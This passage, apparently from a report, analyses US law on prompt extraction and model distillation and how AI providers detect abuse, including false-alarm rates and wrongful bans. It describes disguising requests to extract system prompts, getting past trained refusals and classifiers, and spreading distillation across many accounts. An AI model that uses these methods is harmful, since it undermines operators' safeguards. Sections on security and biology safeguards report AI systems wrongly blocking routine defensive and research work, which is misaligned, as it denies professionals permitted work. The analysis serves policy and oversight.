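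The hardest question is whether a prompt can be an improper means. OpenEvidence might have shown improper means without a ruling on prompts, since using someone else's credentials is a form of misrepresentation. A user with a legitimate account is in a stronger position. Fabio Marino, a lawyer at Womble Bond Dickinson, told Bloomberg Law that such a user could argue that getting information out of an AI tool by asking the right questions is not misappropriation. Grimmelmann called prompt extraction a widely practised form of reverse engineering.

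Goldman pointed to a 1970 case, *duPont v. Christopher*, in which a court found that photographing a half-built factory from the air might be improper. Aerial photography was expensive then, but now anyone can see aerial images on Google Earth. Courts may likewise treat an extraction method as improper while it takes unusual effort, then stop once anyone can use it. Disguising a request for a system prompt as a medical question looks deceptive, but it isn't clear that this counts as misrepresentation, which usually means deceiving a person.

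Pathway also argued that an attempt isn't enough, because the definition of misappropriation requires someone to acquire, disclose or use the secret. It was right about the definition, but the statute also lets courts forbid "threatened" misappropriation. That probably explains why OpenEvidence repeatedly accused Pathway of having acquired or threatened to acquire its secrets. A threat is a reason to order someone to stop, but a weak reason to award damages for secrets they never got.

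If a competitor obtained a prompt, the owner might still struggle to prove that the competitor used it. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), which Beck Reed Riden discuss, an expert testified that a self-driving car company couldn't have developed its technology in ten weeks without its rival's code, and the court accepted this as evidence of misappropriation. OpenEvidence hinted at a similar inference when it said Pathway had grown suspiciously fast. But Pathway says it launched its product in October 2021, a month before OpenEvidence was founded.

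A more recent case shows the risk of suing on suspicion. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI but allowed xAI to try again. xAI had alleged that engineers took its source code before leaving for OpenAI, but it had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI itself acquired or used the code. OpenEvidence's allegations against Pathway had a similar gap. When OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim against Doximity, it no longer had to describe its secrets in court or prove that Doximity had them.

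### Computer misuse

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids obtaining information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. It is mainly a criminal law, but companies can sue under it for certain kinds of harm, usually including a loss of at least $5,000.

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access. His purpose was corrupt, but he was entitled to use the database. The test is whether the person is allowed into that part of the computer, which the Court compared to a gate being up or down. The Court left open whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contracts can too.

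A model's refusal is an unusual access barrier, because the operator's software has already given the system prompt to the model and the user is allowed to send that model messages. On one view, this means the user never enters a restricted part of the computer and only gets an answer the operator didn't want to give. On the other, the operator restricted that part by training the model to withhold the text, so someone who tricks the model gains access just as someone who guesses a password does.

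The first view seems stronger for a system prompt. Courts read the statute narrowly because the same words also define a crime, and the second view could make criminals of hobbyists who get a chatbot to reveal its instructions. The second view is more convincing for a customer's file protected by a real permission check. If the telephone company's app checks who may open each file, a user who defeats the check has bypassed a barrier to access. If the app gives the model access to every file and relies only on the model to withhold them, the user can argue that there was no barrier.

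Pathway Medical relied on *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), in which an appeals court said that the public parts of a website have no limits on access. Pathway argued that OpenEvidence's chatbot was also a public website because anyone could use it without an account. This was only partly true, because according to OpenEvidence, the public could ask only two questions a week, which were answered by a model trained on less data. At that rate, even 24 attempts to get the system prompt would have taken 12 weeks rather than 15 minutes, and they might have reached a different prompt.

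Pathway also quoted *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) for the rule that breaking a website's terms isn't enough to violate the statute. But the defendant in that case lost on this claim because it kept using Facebook's computers after Facebook told it in writing to stop. If Pathway did return after the December letter, that visit may have been a bigger legal risk than all the November prompts.

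The two sides also disagreed about the loss. OpenEvidence said it had spent well over $5,000 investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway replied that Congress didn't intend loss to cover the cost of blocking a competitor that had damaged nothing, and quoted the Supreme Court's remark in *Van Buren* that the statute focuses on "technological harms". OpenEvidence could answer that the statute defines loss to include the reasonable cost of responding to an offence, but that argument works only if the prompts or the false credentials were an offence.

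State laws may reach further. Bloomberg Law's *Celebrity Birthday Data-Theft Claim Advances in Copyright Suit* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal judge let the website Famous Birthdays pursue a competitor for copying its data under California's computer access law. Alleging that the competitor had bypassed technical measures without permission was enough at that stage. An operator whose classifier blocks extraction could try the same argument against someone who bypassed it.

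### Circumventing copyright protection

US copyright law also forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The usual example is breaking the encryption on a film. OpenEvidence argued that its identity checks and its model's trained refusals were such measures and protected its software.

A ruling in another dispute suggests how courts might treat that argument. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET, PCMag and other sites, sued OpenAI for copying its articles. Its sites had robots.txt files, which ask automated programs not to collect certain pages, and it alleged that OpenAI's program ignored them. Federal judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim in December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. He compared the files to a "keep off the grass" sign, which doesn't control access to a lawn. He added that ignoring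 a request isn't circumvention, which requires an act that disables the access control.

An instruction telling a model to keep its system prompt secret is somewhat like a robots.txt file, since both are only requests in words. But a model often follows the instruction and withholds the text, whereas a robots.txt file normally stops nobody. Judge Stein distinguished an earlier case in which a robots.txt file had prevented people from viewing archived pages. A classifier that cuts off an answer is even closer to a lock, and disguising a request to get past it is more than ignoring a notice. His ruling therefore helps people who extract text by prompt less than it helps companies that collect public web pages.

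The US Copyright Office considered prompts more directly in 2024, when researchers asked for an exemption from the circumvention rule to study AI systems. The Office recommended against it, partly because it thought some of the research didn't need an exemption. According to Pathway Medical, it found that the rule doesn't inhibit research that uses adversarial prompts to get around a model's safeguards, because such prompts are technically the same as ordinary ones. The Office's view doesn't bind the courts, and it doesn't protect researchers if a provider closes their accounts or sues them for breach of contract.

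Evidence that a user gave false credentials can support an operator's trade secret or computer misuse claim, but it does little for a circumvention claim. Pathway Medical cited a 2024 decision by a Massachusetts federal court that entering a valid username and password isn't circumvention, even if the person has no right to use them.

### Breach of contract

Contract law fits extraction best, because a company can write its terms to forbid the specific conduct it wants to stop. OpenEvidence's terms prohibited impersonating other people and any "attempt to circumvent" its protective measures. Under that wording, Pathway broke the contract even if it obtained none of the system prompt.

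Pathway replied that there was no contract. Under Massachusetts law, terms displayed on a website don't usually bind visitors who never accept them. This is a good defence for someone who asks a public chatbot a question without signing up, but a weaker one for Pathway's chief medical officer, who registered for an account. OpenEvidence says everyone who registers agrees to the terms.

The bigger weakness of a contract claim is that the plaintiff normally has to show that the breach caused it a loss. Pathway said a conversation that "went nowhere" had caused OpenEvidence none. Even a successful claim over a failed extraction might bring little money. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so an operator that finds its system prompt in a public collection can't enforce its terms against readers who never had an account.

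Companies sometimes add a claim for unjust enrichment, which doesn't need a contract. Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim because federal copyright law already governs unauthorised copying and overrides state claims that protect the same rights. OpenEvidence had a stronger position on this point because it complained about access and confidentiality as well as copying.

### Mass querying and *Compulife v. Newman*

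A provider willingly sells each answer that a distiller collects, so a trade secret claim has to rest on the combined value of millions of answers. Beck Reed Riden found no published decision on whether collecting them is unlawful, but Tishler considers *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) a useful guide.

Anyone could get a quote from Compulife's database of life insurance prices through a public website. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be trade secret misappropriation even though no single quote was secret. The court reasoned that Compulife had given the public permission to look up as many quotes as a person could, but that "a robot can collect more quotes than any human practicably could".

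The comparison fits well on scale. A person who asked one question a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 133 years to match the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of conducting. If the developers used fraudulent accounts to hide the work, as Anthropic alleges, a court would also have a more ordinary reason to call their methods improper.

Other parts of the analogy are weaker. Compulife's website served people looking for insurance, whereas an AI provider sells API access for programs to use and charges for every request, so it can't easily argue that automated use exceeds what it permits. The bot also copied entries from an existing database, while a model generates new answers, and a developer who trains on them gets something that behaves like the original without containing a copy of it. A defendant could plausibly call this reverse engineering,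 which is lawful. Tishler believes a court could easily reject that argument, but she says it is an open question whether breaking the provider's terms makes otherwise lawful reverse engineering improper.

*Compulife* is also of little help to an operator whose system prompt has been extracted. The court said that looking up quotes by hand is unlikely ever to be improper, and Pathway's chief medical officer apparently typed his messages in 15 minutes.

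Even a court that considered mass querying improper would need proof of how the defendant used the answers. The defendant could say it used them only to validate its own model. Elon Musk called this standard practice, and it produces similar traffic. Providers would probably need the defendant's training records to disprove that claim.

The US government has treated distillation mainly as a national security issue. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee on China that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. In April, according to Beck Reed Riden, the White House's science and technology office accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. The accusation increased political pressure on Chinese developers but didn't change what a provider has to prove in court.

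Prosecutors can already charge people with stealing trade secrets, a federal crime with a maximum sentence of ten years for each count, and the FBI has investigated a former xAI engineer over source code he allegedly copied. To use the same law against distillation, prosecutors would have to convince a jury that a model's answers contain a trade secret and that the defendant knew the information was proprietary. The law applies much more easily to source code that an engineer copies from his employer than to answers a customer has paid for.

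### Authors and publishers who test models

Rights holders often have to extract text from a model themselves to prove that the model contains it. OpenAI criticized this practice in February 2024, when it responded to the *New York Times*'s copyright suit by saying that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the results. In 2025 Judge Stein let the newspaper's main copyright claims go ahead. The federal courts have grouped the case with many others over OpenAI's training, all before Stein.

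Stein's ruling in the Ziff Davis case suggests that copies a publisher extracts by prompting are useful evidence. Ziff Davis accused OpenAI of distributing its articles without the information that identifies their owner. OpenAI objected that only the publisher's own lawyers and experts had got ChatGPT to produce the copies. Stein rejected the objection at this early stage because, if ChatGPT had produced copies for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly produced them for others too.

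In the same dispute, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT only displays text to users and doesn't distribute copies of it. Ziff Davis pointed out that OpenAI's terms transfer ownership of the output to the user, which makes the exchange look more like handing over a copy. Stein let the claim proceed. The ownership clause may therefore make OpenAI more responsible for what ChatGPT's answers contain.

Tests by rights holders have become more important since two rulings in 2025 on whether training on books is fair use, an exception to copyright. In the cases against Anthropic and Meta, the judges gave weight to the lack of evidence that the models reproduced much of the authors' books. Beck Reed Riden argue that the fine-tuning experiments by Liu and colleagues supply that kind of evidence. If providers could use their bans on extraction to stop such tests, they would keep authors from getting the evidence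 the courts found missing.

In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, in its lawsuit against OpenAI. GEMA had sued because ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that OpenAI, rather than the person who typed the prompt, was responsible for the output. OpenAI could appeal, and the ruling doesn't bind American courts. But it suggests that a provider can't always blame a user for extracting a protected work, at least when a simple request is enough to extract it.

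### What the courts haven't decided

The table gives a rough assessment of how a claim would fare in an American court in three situations, the first two involving a system prompt and the third involving distillation.

| Law | Genuine account, prompts typed by hand | False credentials, prompts typed by hand | Millions of queries through fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Weak, unless the operator guarded the prompt well and the user disguised the requests | Stronger if the user obtained the prompt | Arguable under *Compulife* |
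| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Weak | Stronger, especially after a written warning | Stronger if the provider had already banned the user |
| Copyright circumvention rule | Weak, though getting past a classifier is a closer case | Weak | Weak |
| Contract | Strong on breach, weak on damages | Strong on breach, weak on damages | Strong on breach, stronger on damages |

The OpenEvidence lawsuits couldn't have clearly resolved the first column because they all involved alleged deception about who was using the account. A better test would be a case where the defendant had a genuine account, obtained it without lying, and extracted a system prompt that the operator could show to the judge. The court would then have to decide whether persuading a model to reveal something is an improper means or a form of reverse engineering, and whether a trained refusal counts as a gate. An appeals court decision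 would carry the most weight, since trial judges don't have to follow one another's rulings.

A court hearing a distillation case would need to answer different questions. One is whether a model's abilities can remain a trade secret when the provider sells access to them. Another is whether companies that had no part in the copying can be liable. Beck Reed Riden imagine a startup that builds its product on a free model and later learns that the model's developer distilled it from a competitor's model. Trade secret law applies to people who knew or had reason to know that a secret was stolen, but it isn't clear how much a startup has to find out about a model that anyone can download.

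Companies have good reasons to settle before a court decides whether extraction by prompt is unlawful. An operator that sues has to show its secret prompt to the judge and probably to its competitor's lawyers, and a provider that sues over distillation invites questions about its own training data. Congress could act sooner by stating whether misleading a model counts as unauthorised access, and by protecting people who do it to test a system or to prove that the system has copied their work.

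## Whether detection can tell abuse from curiosity and testing

A law protecting testers would help them in court, but providers close accounts without waiting for a court ruling. Providers judge users by their conversations and account records, which often don't show a motive. How often providers are wrong depends on how accurate their detectors are, and at least as much on how rare real abuse is.

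### From one message to an account's history

Detection starts with classifiers that score conversations as they happen. Google combines automated systems with human review. Google (2025) describes the process for Vertex AI, its service for businesses that build on its models. If a classifier detects suspicious activity that needs investigation, Google may store the customer's prompts for up to 30 days and let authorised employees read them. The employees may ask the customer for an explanation. Google may suspend access if the customer doesn't address the behaviour, or if the abuse is severe or keeps recurring. Asking first is sensible because a security firm can easily explain an unusual batch of prompts.

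OpenAI flags activity using classifiers, blocklists, reasoning models and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones. Trained staff then review the flagged activity alongside the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or pass the case on for closer investigation.

Mistral describes much less. Mistral AI's *Additional Terms* (2025) let the company monitor use "through automated means" when its products run on Mistral's servers. The terms for customers who run the products on their own servers have no such clause, but they let Mistral carry out one audit a year with ten business days' notice. An audit might find an unlicensed copy of a model, but it is unlikely to find a jailbreak that happened months earlier.

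Scoring messages one at a time misses some of the worst abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian buyer who used Claude to get price quotes and draft tender documents. Each request was ordinary, but together they formed a scheme to evade European export controls. In another case, the operators of a network of fake dating apps had Claude play thousands of invented people, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. In a third, a cell in Yemen split its work on a guided rocket across many sessions.

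An account's history can also protect curious users, because someone who tries a jailbreak once and then returns to ordinary requests looks different from someone who keeps trying. But testers also make repeated attempts, so their history can resemble an attacker's. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, and gives the example of sending hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. A researcher measuring how often a filter fails has to do much the same thing.

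Providers also link accounts. Anthropic has done this using shared payment methods, network addresses, coordinated timing and the technical data attached to requests. Linking can uncover a group that would be missed by looking at each account alone, but it also picks up accounts that weren't used for anything forbidden. When Anthropic investigated freelancers building software for a swarm of attack drones, it found nine linked accounts, but the group had used eight of them only for ordinary work.

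An account also isn't always used by only one person. Anthropic found one that a reseller was using to serve more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, criminals stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so their traffic appeared to come from that company.

Businesses that build on a model face a similar problem with their own users. According to its *Cybersecurity checks*, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation if suspicious activity passes a threshold and the organisation hasn't given each user a separate identifier. If it has, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A telephone company that doesn't assign identifiers could temporarily lose its support bot because of one customer.

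### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a provider handles 1,000,000 conversations, 100 of which contain a real attempt to get past a safeguard. Its detector catches 95% of those attempts and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. That sounds excellent, but it produces 95 correct flags and about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than 9% of the flags are right. In general, the share of flags that are right is

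pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of conversations that contain a real attempt, d is the share of attempts that the detector catches, and f is the share of other conversations that it wrongly flags. When p is tiny, even a very small f produces most of the flags.

A second check can greatly increase the share of flags that are correct. If human reviewers keep 95% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false alarms, about 90 correct flags and 10 false ones remain, so 90% are correct. But this assumes that a conversation that fooled the classifier is no more likely than any other to fool the reviewer, which is often doubtful. A classifier may flag a security engineer because her conversation contains attack code, and a reviewer who doesn't know her job may keep the flag for the same reason. The table includes a case where reviewers wrongly keep 30% of the false alarms because of this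 kind of shared error.

| Situation | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Detector and an independent second check | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Detector and a second check that shares some of its errors | 90 | 300 | 23% |
| Detector alone, with ten times as many real attempts | 950 | 1,000 | 49% |

The example's false alarm rate of 0.1% isn't unfairly high. The best system that Cunningham and colleagues tested refused 0.05% of real traffic, and it covered only one group of weapons. If all those refusals were mistakes, a detector with the same 0.05% rate would produce 500 false alarms in the example, and 16% of its flags would be right.

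A correct flag means only that somebody tried to bypass a safeguard. If curious people and testers made 90 of the 100 attempts, about nine of the 90 correct flags left after the second check would point to someone dangerous. Better recognition of jailbreak prompts wouldn't raise that share, since all 100 attempts used one.

Acting only on repeated flags should protect most users from false alarms, but it works badly for professionals whose work most resembles an attack. Someone who has 100 conversations, each with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of getting at least three. If a security engineer's work sets off the classifier 5% of the time, she has an 88% chance of getting at least three in 100 conversations.

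Detectors may also tend to catch the less skilled offenders. Anthropic observes that users who openly state malice are often unsophisticated, because experienced attackers hide their purpose. For example, a teenager who types that he wants to destroy the world is easier to flag than a state laboratory that describes its work as vaccine research.

### Catching extraction

The simplest way to detect extraction is to compare the model's output with the text an operator or rights holder wants to protect. Software looks for long runs of matching words, much as researchers did when they measured how much of a book a model could reproduce. This suits system prompts because the app already has the text. It is harder for books because the provider would need a copy of every work it had to protect, and a match may be harmless if the book is out of copyright or the passage is a short quotation. Matching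 is also less effective when the model paraphrases the text.

An operator can also put a marker in its system prompt, a random string of characters that would not otherwise appear anywhere. The codes that Serpa and colleagues planted in their experiments worked this way. If the marker appears in an answer, the prompt has almost certainly leaked. If it later appears in a public collection of prompts, the operator knows that the text there came from its app. But a model can reveal most of the instructions without the marker, so its absence is only weak evidence that nothing leaked.

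Both methods detect leaks much better than they detect wrongdoing. A user who asks a bot what it can help with may get half the system prompt in reply. The operator should block that answer but has no reason to punish the user.

In mass querying, no single answer contains anything that the provider wants to withhold. According to Anthropic, the signs of distillation are a huge volume of requests concentrated on a few valuable abilities, with highly repetitive prompts. A developer can hide this volume by dividing it among thousands of accounts. The accounts in the three campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 averaged only about 670 exchanges each.

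Later campaigns were similar. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* gives the figures from a letter Anthropic sent to two senators in June. The other figures in the table come from Anthropic's own accounts.

| Alleged campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, disclosed in February | 16 million | 24,000 | 670 in total |
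| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | 26 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 a day |
| Moonshot AI, one ten-day period | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 a day |
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 860 that day |

Six requests a day is what a student might send. Averages can hide a few very busy accounts, but volume alone probably wouldn't have made most of these accounts stand out. Only Alibaba's busiest day looks extreme, at one request per account every 100 seconds around the clock, but a business using the API could easily exceed that for ordinary reasons.

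The content of the requests was no more useful for detecting the Moonshot campaign. Anthropic says Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' questions to Claude and saved at least some of the answers for training. Those customers were real people who thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, so their questions would have been as varied as anyone else's. Anthropic could recognise the campaign only by working out who was behind the accounts.

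That is why Anthropic tries to attribute suspicious traffic to an organisation rather than ban accounts one by one. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another pool. It now also asks some users to verify their identity if it detects signs of resale or access from a country it doesn't serve, and bans those who don't.

A researcher running a large benchmark, like a distiller, sends thousands of similar prompts about a narrow skill. She usually uses one account under her own name, which is the best evidence that she isn't a distiller. This evidence is weaker if she uses a shared university network or buys access through a reseller, and she may be blocked before anyone looks at it.

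### What is known about mistakes

Security professionals have complained most visibly. Since releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, OpenAI has sent requests that look like risky cyber activity to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. In *Cyber Safety*, OpenAI expects this to affect "a very small portion of traffic" but gives no figure, and concedes that classifiers may flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. *Trusted access for cyber* also warns that, while OpenAI adjusts the safeguards, they may affect security professionals.

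In April, Vaughan (2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*) pointed to dozens of false alarms that users had reported on GitHub. He wrote that repeated flags could lead OpenAI to redirect all of a user's requests until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. In August, Vaughan (2026, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*) listed work that had set off warnings, with routine defensive jobs such as reviewing how a program stores its passwords, assessing a publicly known flaw in a component, and writing a tool that feeds a program random input to find crashes. In the worst cases, he said, the safeguards had stopped the work entirely.

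Dozens of complaints prove that the mistakes happen, but not how common they are, because only annoyed users file reports and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people did the same work without trouble. The ban on the researcher known as log4j is a confirmed error, but it doesn't show how common such errors are either.

Mistakenly rerouting a request does much less harm than mistakenly banning a user. When OpenAI reroutes a request to GPT-5.2, the user gets a weaker answer and a notice but keeps the account. OpenAI plans to replace most account-level checks with checks on individual requests. That would help engineers whose work keeps triggering false alarms, but it would also make gradual misuse harder to detect.

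In biology, the same knowledge can help make a vaccine or a weapon, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of research questions. It accepted that legitimate biologists would meet some refusals. SecureBio found that GPT-6 Astra refused more harmless requests than its predecessor, which gives some idea of how safeguards can hinder legitimate work. Anthropic also describes frustrated biologists who had access through a platform that evaded its regional restrictions. The platform's developer called the refusals excessive and arranged for another company's model to answer the blocked questions.

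Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity it associated with the state institutions of adversary countries. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. In the five cases it describes in detail, it doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. In the *New York Times* article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported that the company couldn't determine whether the research was legitimate and shut it down anyway.

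Anthropic didn't have to settle that question to ban the accounts, because the users had also broken its rules by connecting from countries it doesn't serve. It couldn't use that reason to ban a biologist in Boston who sent the same prompts. The company concluded that a classifier can't reliably identify intent in advanced biology, and that advanced biology abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users.

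Verification gives a provider facts that a prompt doesn't contain, but it doesn't reveal intent. One of the scientists in Anthropic's cases, who was planning to make bird flu better adapted to mammals, worked at a credible institution. A suspected member of the ShinyHunters criminal group claimed to have collected legitimate bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that he had also broken into and extorted. Such a record would have made him look trustworthy to a provider.

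The only published numbers about wrongful bans come from appeals. The table compares three half-years, using Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the January and July editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
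| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose nearly eightfold and successful appeals almost 25-fold. Anthropic doesn't explain the change. It may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, reviewed appeals more generously, or started banning a different kind of account.

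If Anthropic overturned only bans that were mistaken, it wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. If the people who didn't appeal had been innocent as often as those who did, the number would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably much closer to the lower figure, because someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some innocent people don't appeal either, and Anthropic may have wrongly rejected some appeals.

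OpenAI publishes less that is relevant to this question. Its *Trust & transparency* page gives totals for government requests and child safety reports, but none for bans or appeals. European law requires OpenAI to publish data on moderation and complaints, and these data cover services such as ChatGPT and the GPT store, but not the API. *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company files warnings under the category for suspensions and may count several actions for one piece of content. An estimate of wrongful bans based on the suspension figures would therefore include many people who had only received a warning.

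### The price in privacy

To double-check a flag, a human has to read the user's conversation. In the example above, reviewers would read about 1,095 conversations per million to confirm 90 real attempts, and about 1,000 of those would be from people who had done nothing wrong. Some of them would have written about an illness, a divorce or a client's secrets. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can see and binds them to confidentiality, but this doesn't restore the privacy of users whose conversations were flagged by mistake.

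Monitoring can also expose people who have no relationship with the provider. When Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions, an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company unknowingly sent internal code and working passwords from several firms to Anthropic. Anthropic learned this by investigating the traffic. Moonshot was responsible for sending the data, but the engineer had never agreed to let Anthropic's staff examine his work.

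The sharpest dispute in 2026 was over how long providers may keep conversations. Many businesses had contracts for zero data retention, under which a provider deletes prompts and answers once it has processed them. From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, because it can't look for patterns in data it has deleted. By default, none of its staff can read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can see flagged ones, and Anthropic records each access in a log the reviewers can't alter. It deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

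Anthropic predicted that the rule "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Banks and hospitals often can't let an outside company store their records. But Anthropic's biology investigation supports its argument, because the platform that served virologists used zero retention to hide their questions. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the scientists kept reaching its models through partners with zero retention.

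OpenAI proposed a compromise in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across a customer's conversations while the customer keeps the data, or while OpenAI stores it encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff see only the type and severity of a problem. OpenAI told Axios that it needs some context over time, but not access to customers' sensitive data (*OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). In September, Anthropic announced a similar design in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Automated systems analyse data that the customer can store in its own cloud account, and send any flags straight to the customer's staff. Anthropic restored zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 for eligible customers until the system was ready.

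These designs protect privacy by moving the second check from the provider to the customer. A bank may do this check more accurately than the provider, because it knows which employee is a penetration tester and can tell whether someone has stolen a password. The designs work badly if the customer is complicit in the abuse. A reseller that serves banned laboratories won't report itself, and a provider that sees only that an alarm was severe can't easily tell whether the customer's innocent explanation is true. OpenAI would have to either trust the explanation or close the account based only on a severity score.

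Privacy protections can also lead to more refusals. OpenAI runs extra checks on individual requests from API customers with zero retention, whose prompts it does not store, so their staff may have more requests blocked. Google has let Vertex AI customers apply to opt out of having their prompts logged for abuse checks. Its classifiers can still flag suspicious traffic from exempt customers, but its employees have no stored prompts to read afterwards.

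### The numbers that would justify a ban

The most useful figure would be the share of banned accounts that had broken the rule in question, calculated separately for each rule. Outside reviewers could estimate it by examining a random sample of bans under confidentiality, without knowing what the provider's own staff had decided. A sample of 1,000 would measure a rate of 90% to within about two percentage points. The reviewers should also count how many violators seemed to be curious, testing, or trying to obtain something dangerous, with a separate count for each motive and for unclear cases.

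Providers could publish how many false alarms get past human review. That would show whether their two checks are as independent as the 90% figure in the example requires. They should report it separately for security and biology professionals, because a low average could hide a high rate for these groups. Providers could also break down bans, appeals and reversals by cause with little work, since they presumably record why they close each account.

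Reviewing a random sample of conversations is a poor way to count the attempts that a detector misses. In the example, the detector misses five in a million, so reviewers would have to read about 200,000 unflagged conversations to find one. A better test would have authorised testers make known attempts from ordinary-looking accounts while working engineers and biologists submit their normal questions from other accounts. The provider's enforcement staff shouldn't know which accounts are part of the test. To test whether the provider can detect distillation, the same testers could spread a harmless collection task over many accounts while a university runs a large benchmark, and then check whether the provider links the right accounts.

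If the outside review found that 99% of bans for weapons-related bypassing were right, few people would object to closing those accounts quickly, as long as appeals worked. If it found that only 50% were right, providers would have good reason to leave the account open and instead block the request or ask the user to explain it. A single automated flag is almost certainly right less than half the time, and nobody outside the companies can currently tell how often their reviewed decisions are right.
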